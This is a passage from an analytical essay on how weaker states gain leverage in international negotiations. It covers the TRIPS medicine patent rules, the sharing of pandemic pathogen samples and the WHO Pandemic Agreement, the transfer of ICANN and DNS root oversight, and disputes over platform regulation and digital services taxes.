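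They also kept their coalition together. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, an article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, argues that this prevented the United States and the European Union from outmanoeuvring them. They were lucky too. Letters containing anthrax had killed several Americans that autumn, and the US health secretary had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic to get a lower price. After that, it was hard to tell countries with millions of AIDS patients that they could not do the same.

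The declaration changed the law only a little. It confirmed that governments could choose the grounds for compulsory licences, a right India had won in the original negotiations, and could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency. It also gave the poorest countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines, a deadline the WTO later extended to 2033. The main benefit was political, since it became harder for a richer government to argue that a country using these powers was breaking the rules.

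Ministers postponed a decision on how to help countries without drug factories. Under TRIPS, medicine made under a compulsory licence had to be mainly for the home market, so these countries could issue a licence but had nobody to make the medicine. In August 2003 the WTO agreed on an export system. The importing country tells the WTO how much it needs, the exporting country issues a licence for exactly that amount, and the manufacturer marks the product to prevent its diversion to richer markets.

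Only Rwanda and Canada have completed the process. Rwanda notified the WTO in 2007, and the Canadian company Apotex shipped about 15.6 million tablets of a three-drug HIV combination in 2008 and 2009. At two tablets a day, that was enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex had started work on the drug in 2004 and said it would not go through the process again. The system has been used so little partly because it is complex, but also because Indian companies could still export copies of older drugs without a licence, and patent owners later licensed many newer HIV drugs to those companies voluntarily.

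### Bird flu: samples for vaccines

Laboratories around the world had shared influenza viruses for decades through a World Health Organization (WHO) network. The virus keeps changing, so scientists need recent samples to track it and to make vaccines that match it. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infected people but often killed those it did. By 16 February 2007 Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, the most deaths of any country, according to an early account published by the American Society of International Law.

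*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's decision to withhold bird flu samples to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away samples and then could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

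The samples were valuable because rich countries were afraid. The political scientist Elbe describes governments scrambling to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs when there was not enough for everyone, and poorer countries realising that they would lose out. Indonesia risked little by refusing to share the samples, since it did not expect to get much vaccine. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million for vaccine production and a stockpile, but Indonesia kept refusing.

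Indonesia also had a plausible legal case. No treaty governed the WHO network. WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, oblige countries to report "public health information" but don't expressly mention samples. Fidler is less convinced by Indonesia's appeal to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their biological resources. That treaty protects things that countries have conserved and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to eradicate it. But he concludes that the legal arguments mattered less than Indonesia's possession of the samples.

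### Did withholding endanger everyone?

The United States told WHO's annual assembly in May 2007 that withholding viruses "greatly threatens global public health". The objection was serious because, without Indonesian samples, scientists could have missed signs that the virus was starting to spread easily between people, tests and vaccines could have gone out of date, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer.

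One answer is for countries to share viruses unconditionally for tracking the disease and bargain only over their use in commercial products. Fidler shows that the health regulations could be read this way. But this would have removed much of Indonesia's leverage. Experts had already warned about unequal access to vaccines for years before the refusal, without getting a system to fix it. In *One world, one health*, an interview with several infectious disease specialists, Horby argues that Indonesia's stand had a positive effect because it forced people to think about sharing the benefits of research. Luckily, H5N1 did not cause a human pandemic during the dispute, so we don't know how much harm the delay could have done, and the outcome does not show that the tactic was safe.

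The assembly agreed in 2007 to negotiate a new system, and the members reached a deal in April 2011. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries send samples to WHO's network, and a company that wants one has to sign a binding contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* reports that vaccine makers typically either donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production or reserve that much for WHO at affordable prices. WHO must receive its share in "real time", as the doses are produced, instead of waiting until richer customers have theirs. Companies also help pay for laboratories and preparations in poorer countries.

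According to *15 years of PIP implementation*, WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts, secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and collected $350 million. If manufacturers produced a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO would have about 110 million to distribute. That is far less than poorer countries would need, but in the 2009 influenza pandemic they had no contracts and depended mostly on donations. The contracts remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since then.

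*Navigating the policy landscape* (Geng and Yu, 2026) describes two large gaps. The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and its contracts apply to physical samples but not to genetic sequences. A sequence is the virus's genetic code written out as data. Once someone posts it online, a laboratory can often begin designing a vaccine without a sample of the virus.

A country can also lose its leverage when a virus spreads, because the leverage lasts only while few places have the virus. In 2016 Brazilian law slowed foreign researchers' access to samples of Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. Negotiations over access became pointless, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect samples.

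### Covid: permission without know-how

For Covid, that period ended almost immediately. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies started designing vaccines within days. Rich countries ordered most of the early doses before regulators had approved any.

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend protection of patents, copyrights, industrial designs and trade secrets for products used against Covid. More than a hundred countries came to support the proposal, and in May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed a broad waiver. Drug companies argued that a waiver would discourage investment before the next pandemic, though governments had paid for much of the vaccines' development and ordered doses in advance.

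The WTO reached a decision in June 2022, twenty months after the request. It covered only vaccine patents, not trade secrets, treatments or tests. For five years, developing countries could authorise companies to make patented Covid vaccines and export any share of them, which removed the export limit that the 2003 system had tried to get around. When the decision came, the world already had more vaccine than it could use. No country is known to have used the decision, and talks about extending it to treatments and tests ended without agreement.

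A vaccine is much harder to copy than an HIV pill. Regulators will usually approve a copied pill if the drug reaches the same level in the blood, but a new vaccine manufacturer usually has to run its own clinical trials. Vaccine makers grow living cells or wrap fragile genetic material in tiny particles of fat, and small changes in the process can change the product. A patent describes the invention but leaves out much of what a factory needs to know, such as how to keep large batches consistent. Even the broader waiver that India and South Africa wanted could not have forced companies to teach their methods to competitors.

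Moderna, the American maker of one of the leading Covid vaccines, offers a good test because it voluntarily gave up enforcing its patents in lower-income countries. Citeline's *Global Summit Hears Pledges To Cut Pandemic Vaccine Development Times* reported its pledge "never" to enforce its vaccine patents there. By early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, had reproduced the vaccine in its laboratory from published information. Skilled scientists could therefore copy it without Moderna's help, but turning a laboratory batch into an approved product takes much more work. Moderna also planned a factory in Kenya but put it on hold in 2024, citing weak demand.

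Two other companies had both permission and know-how. The Serum Institute of India made more than a billion doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021 under a licence that came with technical help. But India restricted exports that spring when its own epidemic worsened, leaving African countries short of doses. Aspen, in South Africa, had a factory and a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand, but it received no orders because international buyers already had enough.

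Supporters of the waiver can fairly reply that a quick decision in 2020 would have given manufacturers more time, and that the threat of a waiver may have encouraged companies to grant licences, but the countries that needed vaccines most would still have lacked factories. The World Economic Forum's *A benchmark for action* (2026) reports that regional manufacturers meet 29% of vaccine demand in Southeast Asia and 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only 1% in Africa. African manufacturers interviewed for the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *African Vaccine Manufacturing 2026 Supply Landscape* (2026) reported waits of up to three years for approval from national regulators, among other problems.

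### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Technology transfer was the last point they settled. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final session of more than 24 hours in which some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. In the adopted text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), governments promise to promote transfers "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse. But governments may attach conditions to public research money, which is a way to obtain know-how before a company has finished its product.

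Countries also agreed to extend the exchange of samples for vaccines beyond influenza.

| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses and other pathogens | Influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the sample contracts | Included |
| WHO's share in a pandemic | Typically at least 10% of vaccines, donated or at affordable prices | Target of 20% of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it donated |
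| Obligations on companies | Contracts with WHO | Contracts with WHO, terms still under negotiation |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Not yet open for signature |

Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they intended to finish by May 2026. WHO (2026) announced that the talks needed more time and that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is done. The agreement will then take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and stayed out of the final negotiations.

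On 22 May 2026 the assembly gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' plan, pathogens and raw data would stay in national or regional institutions, and users would have to accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's plan would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several ways to get access. Both plans include contracts and would give each sample an identifier that stays attached to the data derived from it.

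The main disagreement is over when companies should have to commit. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that imposing full obligations on early research would slow it, burden small companies and encourage scientists to get their data elsewhere. In September 2026 the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that polarisation over access could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

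James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, also doubts that access to samples gives poorer countries reliable leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he points out that companies can often get a pathogen from another source and that proving which sample they used may be impractical. Love would impose the obligations when a company applies for approval to sell its product. This would be harder to evade, but the approvals companies need most are in rich countries, whose governments would have to be willing to enforce obligations that mainly benefit others.

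Pakistan, speaking for countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, offered a partial answer in November. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes its delegate: "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Delay is harmful at the start of a pandemic, so companies may accept obligations in return for quick and lawful access. Geng and Yu found that 93 countries already have national rules covering access to pathogens. Under the agreement, countries would stop applying any rules that conflicted with the new system, so companies would not have to negotiate with each government separately.

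Negotiators ended their ninth round on 13 November 2026 without a deal, though they reported progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March, ahead of the assembly in May 2027. By then, seven years will have passed since the pandemic that prompted the agreement began. If Elbe is right that fear gave Indonesia's samples their value, the delay probably favours the countries that have vaccine makers.

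## Internet names and addresses

From 1998 to 2016 the United States had the final say over the list at the top of the internet's naming system. Other governments spent much of that time trying to end or share this power, but they had no alternative system to turn to. In the Pandemic Agreement talks, by contrast, negotiators worry that companies will get their virus samples elsewhere.

### The root

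The domain name system translates the names people use on the internet into the numbers computers use to find each other. To look up www.example.fr, a computer, usually the internet provider's, queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .fr. Those direct it to the server for example.fr, which supplies the number. Root servers hold a list, called the root, of the servers responsible for each of about 1,400 endings, such as .fr and .com.

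Whoever controls this list can add an ending or give an existing one to a new operator. In theory they could also delete a country's ending, and the websites and email addresses that use it would stop working for most of the world within days.

Any government can set up its own root. A group of mostly European engineers ran one from 2002 to 2008 as a safeguard, and restarted it in 2013. It copied the official list, so its users noticed no difference. The harm begins when two lists disagree. If one country gave .shop to a local company while everyone else gave it to another, the same address would lead to different websites, and email could reach the wrong person. A breakaway group with 10% of the world's users would lose reliable contact with the other 90%, while those who stayed would lose it with only 10%. Arthur's increasing returns are strongest here, because a name is meant to mean the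 same thing to everyone. Governments have more room with telephone numbers. Powers (2014), reviewing a book by Hill, notes that national authorities administer them, whereas internet names are centrally controlled.

The original format for internet addresses allows about 4.3 billion of them, and early American users got theirs in huge blocks. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had 16.8 million. The central pool ran out in February 2011, when each of the five regional registries that hand out addresses got one of the last five blocks, regardless of how many addresses its region already held. This helped Africa's supply last longer than the others. Most latecomers now have to buy addresses from earlier holders, share one among many customers, or use a newer format that allows far more addresses.

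### How ICANN began

Until the late 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept the master lists of names and numbers under American research contracts, and a company called Network Solutions ran .com and published the root, the top-level list of endings. As businesses moved online, decisions about new endings became worth money. In 1997 Postel and other engineers agreed with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and several other bodies on a plan for an organisation in Geneva to manage new endings. The United States did not support the plan. *Governing The Internet* (2016), an essay by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, cites an April 1997 memo to the ITU from the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright.

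In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the other twelve root servers to take the list from his computer instead of the company's. They did, and nobody's connection broke. American officials then told him to reverse the change, and he did. A few dozen engineers could therefore have moved the root that year if they had agreed to, but none wanted to defy the government that paid for much of their work.

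The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the ITU to run the internet, so it invited the internet's users and engineers to form a private non-profit corporation. That corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was set up in California in autumn 1998. Cowhey and Aronson's *Internet Governance* describes how Washington gave up much of its authority to a technical community drawn mainly from elite American institutions, which then won over scientists elsewhere. Foreign engineers therefore joined the system before most of their governments took an interest in it, and a government that wanted to replace ICANN could not count on its own experts to support it.

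Shull, Twomey and Yoo explain in *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions* that Washington kept control through contracts. ICANN processed requests to change the root, and the Commerce Department approved each one. The department could give the work to someone else when the contract expired. Other governments had only an advisory committee.

The United States meant to oversee internet names and addresses only briefly, and its policy statement of June 1998 set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for withdrawal. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the disputes over ICANN, explains why it stayed longer. ICANN's founders chose its first board somewhat secretly, and the Commerce Department approved ICANN on condition that its members would help elect later boards. ICANN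 delayed the elections and reduced the number of elected seats. When voters chose critics such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, of the German hacker group Chaos Computer Club, the rest of the board kept them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN to govern itself, which gave the United States a reason to stay.

### The World Summit, 2003–2005

The UN approved a World Summit on the Information Society in 2001, with meetings in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. According to *Who should govern the Internet?* in Issues in Science and Technology, the summit responded in particular to developing countries' worries about whether they would benefit from the internet. Control of the root soon became its most contentious subject. Governments could not agree in Geneva, so they asked a working group of 40 people to study the issue. The group's July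 2005 report offered four options, from leaving things nearly as they were to creating a council of governments that would take over the Commerce Department's role.

On 30 June the United States had already announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root, without mentioning an end date. In August the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, a domain ending for pornographic sites, after conservative groups in the United States complained. Several other governments also disliked .xxx, but the request showed them that American domestic politics could influence the root.

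The European Union had largely sided with Washington until late September, when it proposed at the last preparatory meeting that governments jointly set the principles for managing names and addresses, while private bodies did the daily work. The proposal surprised the Americans and encouraged countries such as Brazil, China and Iran, which had wanted change all along. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice pressed the Europeans to reconsider in a letter to the British foreign secretary, whose country then held the EU presidency. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, wrote the same month in a newspaper article, quoted by Lipscy, that many people thought American authority over the internet's core resources "should be shared with the international community".

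The EU had changed sides about seven weeks before the summit, which left little time to build a common position with countries whose views on free speech it did not share. It also had nothing to withhold, because American networks could use the root without European permission, whereas an American satellite over the Atlantic had needed European telephone calls. The deal that delegates reached on the evening before the Tunis summit opened left ICANN and its American contract unchanged. It created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and campaigners could discuss internet policy but had no power to oversee anyone or make binding decisions.

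The agreement recognised that governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and should not interfere with each other's country-code domains. It also promised "enhanced cooperation" without defining it. Critics of the American role could quote these passages for years, but they could not enforce them.

### Dubai and Snowden

Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give all governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew it. The final text barely addressed the internet, but an attached nonbinding resolution encouraged the ITU to take a larger role in the internet. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe refused to sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign,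 89 did.

The countries that joined the 1906 radio convention could refuse to serve outsiders' ships, but the 89 signatories in Dubai had no such power. Their treaty did not cover the root, and they could not disconnect the United States without losing most of what their citizens used online. Cowhey and Aronson's *Theory before Policy* calls a great power's ability to block alternatives to existing arrangements "negative agenda power". The United States used it in both Tunis and Dubai.

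Blocking had a drawback, however. Mueller recalls that governments in Dubai kept pointing out that American support for private, shared governance contradicted the American government's special power over ICANN. He believes this convinced the Obama administration that the best solution was to do what it had first promised.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance online. Mueller says the spying had no connection with control of the root, but thinks it was reasonable for people to link the two politically. That October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical organisations called for faster "globalization" of ICANN's functions. This may have damaged the American position more than the vote in Dubai, because Washington had said it was resisting governments on the engineers' behalf. Brazil, whose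 president had been a target of the spying, offered to host a conference on the internet's future.

### The transfer, 2014–2016

The Commerce Department announced on 14 March 2014, six weeks before the Brazilian conference, that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, campaigners and governments that took part in ICANN. A proposal had to have broad support, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of the service's users, and preserve an open internet. The department also ruled out any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*.

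The people negotiating inside ICANN also insisted that it become more accountable before the contract ended. ICANN wanted to be free of the contract, so they could demand reforms until then but would have little hold over the corporation afterwards. The department agreed that the reforms had to come first. This added to the delay, and the final proposal reached Washington in March 2016.

| | Until September 2016 | Afterwards |
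|---|---|---|
| Changes to the root | ICANN processes them, Commerce Department approves | An ICANN subsidiary processes them, no government approves |
| Publishing the root | Verisign, successor to Network Solutions, under an agreement with the department | Verisign, under a contract with ICANN |
| Main check on ICANN | The department can award its contract to someone else | Groups of participants can reject budgets and remove the board |
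| Other governments | Advise the board | Advise the board, which needs a 60% vote to reject advice that no government opposed |
| ICANN's legal home | California | California |

Governments collectively became one of five groups that share the new powers over ICANN, and four of the five can remove the entire board. But the governments' group cannot vote when the others challenge a board decision based on governments' advice.

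Domestic politics made a transfer to governments almost impossible. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans argued that even the private plan would give Russia and China control and lead to censorship. Congress barred the department from spending money on the transfer for two years, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge rejected their request on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired that night. A proposal to give the role to a UN agency would surely have failed. Many of the governments that wanted to end US oversight did not want a UN agency either. Mueller describes Brazil as supporting national sovereignty but also demanding consistency, since a system that belonged to all its participants should not be overseen by the United States.

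### Why the United States let go

The timing suggests that outside pressure worked. Washington had said in 2005 that it would keep its oversight role, and it changed its position fifteen months after Dubai and nine months after Snowden. Mueller also argued in 2016 that the special American role encouraged other governments to push for control, the opposite of what Cruz believed. But the governments that had pushed longest got little, since China and Russia wanted states to take over the root and no state did. Brazil and the Europeans found the offer acceptable, which left the others without the allies they had briefly had in 2005.

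Raustiala, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, calls what the United States gave up "a vestige" of control. This is largely right. Approving changes to the root was mostly clerical, and deleting another country's domain ending would have destroyed trust in the whole system. The United States also kept a more useful power, since American courts can order Verisign, which is based in Virginia, to hand over any .com name. Officials had seized many such names before 2014. Even a rarely used power can matter, though. Mueller says the Commerce Department had used its control several times to limit free expression, and the request over .xxx is the obvious example. The concession was easier to make because the United States had little to lose, but that had been true for years, so it doesn't explain why the Americans made it in 2014.

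Finally, the 1998 plan probably mattered most for the form of the transfer. When pressure rose, Washington already had a private corporation to hand the root to, and could satisfy many of its critics without giving their governments control. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), a summary of Mueller's history, calls the transfer, which came sixteen years late, the gradual realisation of the original vision and partly blames ICANN's early troubles for the delay. The announcement of 2005 is hard to reconcile with this account, because a government carrying out a plan does not usually declare that it will keep what it planned to give away.

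Lipscy's theory of outside options explains much of the difference between ICANN and INTELSAT, whose members had alternatives and won better terms within nine years. Nobody had a comparable alternative to the root, and American authority over it lasted eighteen years despite widespread complaints. The theory explains 2016 less well, because the United States gave up that authority although other states still had no good alternative. This is less of a problem for the theory because power did not pass to the dissatisfied states, unlike in INTELSAT, and because a split in the internet seemed a little more likely after the Snowden disclosures, so the United States had something to lose by keeping its authority.

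The transfer did not end complaints about who runs ICANN. The Council on Foreign Relations' interview with Raustiala, *What's Next for ICANN in the Absence of U.S. Oversight?*, opens with the criticism that American and Western interests dominate the model at the expense of emerging economies, where user numbers are growing fastest. Taking part costs time and money, as Mueller concedes, and the specialists and businesses that can afford it have the most influence.

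### China without the root

China wanted governments to control the root, but it has been able to censor the internet at home without that. *The Rising Geopolitics* (2016) describes China as a vocal supporter of government control, in the name of "national cyber sovereignty" and tighter control of information. China's internet connections to the rest of the world pass through a small number of gateways run by state companies. Filters there block banned sites and send false answers to requests for their addresses. Websites inside the country have to register with the authorities, and companies must delete what censors object to. None of this requires a change to the root, because the filters act on the answers after the root has been consulted.

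The filters sometimes affected foreigners. In March 2010, people in Chile who looked up sites such as Facebook got false addresses because their requests had reached a Beijing copy of a root server. The server's operator cut the copy off from users abroad.

In 2006 China also made endings in Chinese characters work on its domestic networks, without waiting for ICANN to add them to the single root. ICANN began to accept country endings in other scripts in late 2009 and approved China's in 2010. Arabic-speaking countries and Russia had also asked for them, so China's experiment was only one of the reasons. A large country whose people mostly read sites in their own language loses less than others by departing from the single root, so ICANN had good reason to include Chinese endings in it.

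Few other latecomers could copy China's internet controls. China built its gateways and filters while its internet was still small, and it had domestic companies ready to replace the foreign sites it blocked. The same controls would be much harder to impose in a country with many private cables abroad and citizens who already relied on foreign services.

### The review of December 2025

The UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in New York on 16 and 17 December 2025. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that developing countries complained of a "governance deficit", in which governments and companies in rich countries increasingly shaped decisions that affected them. Some wanted a separate place for governments within the Internet Governance Forum, while the EU and others wanted to protect the forum's mixed membership.

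The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's economic and social department, and requests that the Secretary-General propose stable funding. As a compromise, it also calls on the forum to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Countries reaffirmed that internet governance should remain global and open to companies, engineers and campaigners as well as states. The document's sixteen paragraphs on internet governance do not mention ICANN or the root.

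CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* reports that nobody asked for a vote on the WSIS+20 text, though India thought it was not ambitious enough. The next review is due in 2035. Permanence keeps the Internet Governance Forum's mandate from expiring but gives the forum no authority over anyone. Mueller had questioned months earlier whether it was still the right place for these debates. Internet use rose from just over 15% of the world's people in 2005 to 74% in 2025, but was only 23% in low-income countries.

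ICANN continues to decide which endings enter the root. Its 2026 round for new ones drew 1,615 applications, according to CircleID's *Featured Blogs*.

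## Rules and taxes for foreign internet platforms

Governments that had little say over the internet's domain names could still make rules for the companies that served their citizens. By the mid-2010s the largest of those companies were American. People in Europe, Canada and India used Google and Facebook, and few countries outside China had substitutes of similar quality. The platforms could serve a country with little equipment there, so a government's main leverage over them was the money they earned from local advertisers and sellers.

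### India and Free Basics

Free Basics was a Facebook service that let people open a small group of websites, including a simple version of Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook set the conditions websites had to meet to be included, and a local phone operator carried the traffic for free. In India the operator was Reliance Communications, which launched the service in a few states in February 2015 and nationwide that November. In December the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked for public comments on whether operators should be able to charge different prices for different content, and told Reliance to suspend the service.

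On 8 February 2016 TRAI (2016), India's telecom regulator, barred operators from charging different prices for data based on content. Business Standard (2016) reported that operators that disobeyed would be fined 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees (about $74,000). Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

TRAI could easily enforce the ban without Facebook's cooperation because it applied to phone operators, which TRAI already regulated. It also helped that few Indians had come to rely on Free Basics. If millions had, Indian websites would have had a reason to accept Facebook's conditions to reach them, and each website that joined would have made Free Basics more attractive. TRAI acted before the increasing returns Arthur described could take hold. But the ban stopped only a new product. Facebook's ordinary service, which already had more than 100 million users in India,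 continued as before.

Facebook argued that a few free websites were better than none for people who could not afford data. In December 2016, TRAI said India was losing a great deal because internet use was growing slowly, and it recommended a free monthly data allowance that rural customers could use on any site. By then a new operator, Reliance Jio, had entered the market with months of free data and forced its rivals to cut prices. The ban therefore hurt poor users much less than it might have, though TRAI could not have counted on this when it imposed the ban in February.

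### The European Union's data rules

The European Union (EU) regulated the platforms after its citizens had come to depend on them. Its General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, when Facebook was fourteen years old and Google nearly twenty. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can ask a company to show them their data or delete it. The rules cover any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

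The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of such rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect", a term from a 2012 article that she expanded into a book in 2020. She argues that the effect requires a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and a willingness to set stricter rules than other countries do. The rules must also protect people who cannot move away, which is generally true of consumers but often not of investors. It must also be impractical or expensive for companies to treat different markets differently. When all these conditions hold, a company finds it cheapest to follow the strictest rules everywhere, and other countries benefit without bargaining for it.

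The last condition often fails for data. A company will apply the European rules worldwide if the revenue it would lose elsewhere is less than the cost of running a separate version for Europe. Otherwise it will keep two versions. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main European privacy rights to its customers around the world. Facebook, which earns its money from targeted advertising, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which took them outside the regulation. Countries in those regions that wanted the same protection had to pass their own laws, as Brazil did in 2018, and their power to enforce them depended on how much their markets were worth to Facebook.

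The regulation is also hard to enforce against companies that earn nothing in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from online photographs and had no office or customers in the EU. French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, but it refused to accept their authority. Meta, Facebook's parent company, contested its record €1.2 billion fine in 2023 but kept operating in Europe, where it had billions in revenue to protect. The EU later relied on the same market power to apply its AI Act to foreign developers.

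### How digital services taxes work

Under long-standing international rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if they come from physical activities on its territory, so a platform can earn a great deal from a country's users and owe little tax there. Governments negotiated for years over Pillar One, a global plan to give some of the tax to the countries where users live. Meanwhile, several of them introduced digital services taxes. These tax revenue because a company can move its profits abroad more easily than it can move its customers.

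Britain's tax, introduced in April 2020, is 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The first £25 million is exempt, so a group that earns £1,025 million from British users pays 2% of £1,000 million, or £20 million. If the group's profit margin is 40%, the tax takes about 5% of its profit, but at a margin of 5% it takes about 39%. Companies with margins below 2.5% can use a different calculation that reduces their tax.

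Receipts from Britain's Digital Services Tax rose from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25. The tax did not drive the platforms away, and the share of British internet users on social media grew from 88% in 2019 to 96% in 2024. A review of the tax found that some companies had passed on part of the cost by raising prices, and British advertisers and sellers had few alternatives. Dependence on the platforms therefore affected who bore the cost of the tax more than whether Britain could collect it.

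American companies pay most of these digital services taxes. CCIA, an industry group, calls the taxes discriminatory and estimates in its *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) that Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion in 2025. Britain says its tax applies wherever a company has its headquarters. Both are partly right. The thresholds exempt small companies of every nationality, but when governments set them, they knew which companies were large enough to pay.

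France began taxing digital revenue at 3% in 2019, and the United States responded by threatening tariffs on French goods. In 2021 the United States agreed with several European governments to hold off on tariffs while negotiations on the global plan continued, and those governments promised to drop their taxes once the plan took effect. India and Turkey later accepted similar terms. That truce has lapsed, according to the Tax Foundation (2026), and the global plan has not taken effect. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reported that Britain would keep its tax until a deal was in place. The delay helped the taxing governments, as delay had helped Comsat in the INTELSAT talks.

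### India and Canada withdraw their taxes

India had two levies. From 2016, an Indian business that bought advertising from a foreign company with no taxable base in India had to withhold 6% of the payment and give it to the government. From 2020, foreign online sellers and marketplaces paid 2% of their Indian sales. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024, a month after its truce with the United States ended, citing complaints from businesses that its scope was unclear. It abolished the 6% levy from 1 April 2025.

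President Trump was due to announce new tariffs the next day, so the Indian government probably hoped that dropping the 6% levy would help, but it gained little. Trump announced a 26% tariff on Indian goods on 2 April, and by the end of August many of them faced a 50% tariff, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

Canada gave way even faster. Its 3% tax became law in 2024 and applied retroactively from 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two days later the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced the withdrawal "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement". Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025) reported that the two countries aimed to reach a deal by 21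 July. They missed that deadline, and in August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

Withdrawing the tax restarted the talks, but Canada gave it up before getting anything firm in return. Canada might have done better to suspend the tax and offer permanent repeal as part of a signed agreement, although Trump might not have accepted a suspension.

### Britain, France and Turkey

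Britain kept its digital services tax in the trade deal it reached with the United States in May 2025. France kept its tax too, despite a US threat in June 2026 of a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne (Feng, Yicai, 2026). Later that month, Trump extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals made with the Country" (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

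British business groups warned that a dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*, 2026). In August the government signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In September campaigners urged the government in an open letter to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026).

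Turkey chose a middle course, cutting its digital services tax from 7.5% to 5% in 2026 and planning a further cut to 2.5% in 2027 (Euronews, 2026).

### Promises in trade agreements

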